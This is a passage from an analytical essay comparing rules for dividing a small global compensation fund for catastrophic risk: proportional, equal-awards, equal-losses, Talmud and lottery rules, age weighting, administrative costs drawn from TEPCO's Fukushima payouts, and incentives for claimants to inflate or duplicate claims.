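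The choice of rule matters less as the fund grows. With 190 to divide, the girl would get 95 under the proportional rule, 90 under equal awards and 96.7 under equal losses. With 200, everyone would be paid in full. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about a state so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life. It may not matter very much whether such a state gives 0.1% or 10%, as long as it gives something.

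### When the fund is tiny

A real fund would probably be much further from paying in full. Senator Sanders's fund might pay out $350 billion a year, which is about $42 for each person in the world. Jones's figure of $100,000 a person comes to $820 trillion.

Under equal awards, everyone would then get $42. The cap matters only to people who claim less than that, and there may not be any. Even in Burundi, where the income-based method gives a very low value, a 1% risk of death is worth $450. The engineer and the girl would each still get $42 if the fund halved the engineer's claim for consent and doubled the girl's. The Talmud rule gives the same result, because $42 is also less than half of the smallest claim.

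This also removes most disputes about probability. If a statistical life is worth $2.5 million, a claim exceeds $42 whenever the risk of death is above about one in 60,000. People who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 10% could therefore agree on the payment. Someone who thinks the risk is zero would still object to paying anything.

The other rules produce very unequal payments. If the fund used the income-based values and paid claims in proportion to their size, it could cover about $1.71 of every $1,000 claimed. The subscriber would get $164, the girl $19 and the person in Burundi 77 cents. The earlier argument over prices therefore still matters when the fund is small, unless the fund uses a rule that ignores prices.

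The equal-losses rule would give bizarre results. Suppose a 1% risk gives each person a claim of $625 for every year of life they have left. Under this rule the fund pays the largest claims first, and newborns have the largest claims. If there are 130 million children of each age, babies under one would get about $1,500 each, one-year-olds $900 and two-year-olds $270. Everyone aged three or over, including the girl, would get nothing.

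Instead of sending everyone $42, the fund could hold a lottery and pay 3.5 million people their full $100,000. Broome recommends lotteries for goods that can't be divided, with better odds for people with stronger claims. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2015), in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths*, object that the right odds are almost impossible to work out. Equal odds would avoid that problem, and $100,000 could change the girl's life in a way that $42 can't. But she would have only a one-in-2,300 chance of winning each year. Money can be divided, so it's hard to justify giving nothing to almost everyone in danger.

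### An equal floor and a few weights

A fund could divide part of its money equally and the rest in proportion to what each claimant is still owed. Suppose ours splits 40 of its 80 equally, so the girl, the subscriber and the engineer get 13.3 each. They are still owed 86.7, 46.7 and 26.7, a total of 160. The other 40 pays a quarter of each remaining claim, which brings the totals to 35, 25 and 20. The girl gets the most because she claims the most, but nobody gets a trivial amount.

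The weighted part has to be worth its cost. If it cost $5 to assess each person, the world fund would spend about $41 billion on assessments and have $37 a person left. Someone whose weighted share would otherwise have been $45 would get less than the $42 from an equal split. Only people whose shares were at least 13% above the average would gain from the weighting.

Even simple categories take a lot of staff. TEPCO said in *Regarding start of reparation payouts for losses due to Voluntary Evacuation* (2012) that it had 7,600 people working on compensation and would need about 13,100 at the peak once it began paying residents outside the evacuation zones. That is 5,500 more staff for 1.5 million residents. At that ratio, paying everyone in the world would take about 30 million staff, who would use up $300 billion of the $350 billion if each cost $10,000 for a year. A fund that paid through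 mobile phones and existing identity records could manage with far fewer, but many of the people hardest to reach have neither.

Payments can also go on for a long time. By April 2025, TEPCO had paid about 1,986,000 claims from voluntary evacuation, according to its *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). The payments totaled ¥447.1 billion, or about ¥225,000 (roughly $1,500) each. Costs that are tolerable for a payment of that size could easily use up a payment of $42.

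The fund should therefore use only weights that are cheap to check and make a large difference. Age is the best candidate. If everyone got one share and each of the world's 2.4 billion children got a second, an adult would receive about $33 and a child $65. If children got five times as much as adults, as in the first Fukushima payments, an adult would receive about $20 and a child $98. The fund would need only each person's date of birth, although many children have no birth certificate.

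Weighting payments by country would be harder to justify. A person's country is easy to check, but the right weight depends on how likely extinction is compared with disasters that leave survivors, and income is a poor guide to who would die. Scores for consent, benefits and voice are hard to check for each person, and most of them should be small anyway. A fund could leave all of them out at this scale without treating anyone very unfairly.

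Weights also give people a reason to lie. Suppose the engineer claims 80 instead of 40 and nobody notices. By coincidence, the engineer would get 26.7 under four of the rules, but the gain from lying is very different:

| Rule | Honest claim of 40 | False claim of 80 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 16 | 26.7 | 10.7 |
| Equal awards | 26.7 | 26.7 | 0 |
| Equal losses | 0 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
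| Talmud | 20 | 26.7 | 6.7 |

Equal awards has a different weakness, which is that a claimant can gain by splitting a claim between false identities. If the engineer registers as two people, each claiming 20, there are four claimants and each gets 20. The engineer collects 40 instead of 26.7. Under the proportional rule, the two identities would get 8 each, so the engineer would still get 16.

A fund that pays equal shares should spend its checking budget on catching duplicate and invented claimants, while one that pays in proportion to claims has to check the size of each claim. A fund with an equal floor and an extra share for children has to catch duplicate and invented claimants and also check ages. Parents might claim that a 19-year-old is 17, but for most families that lie could work for only a few years.
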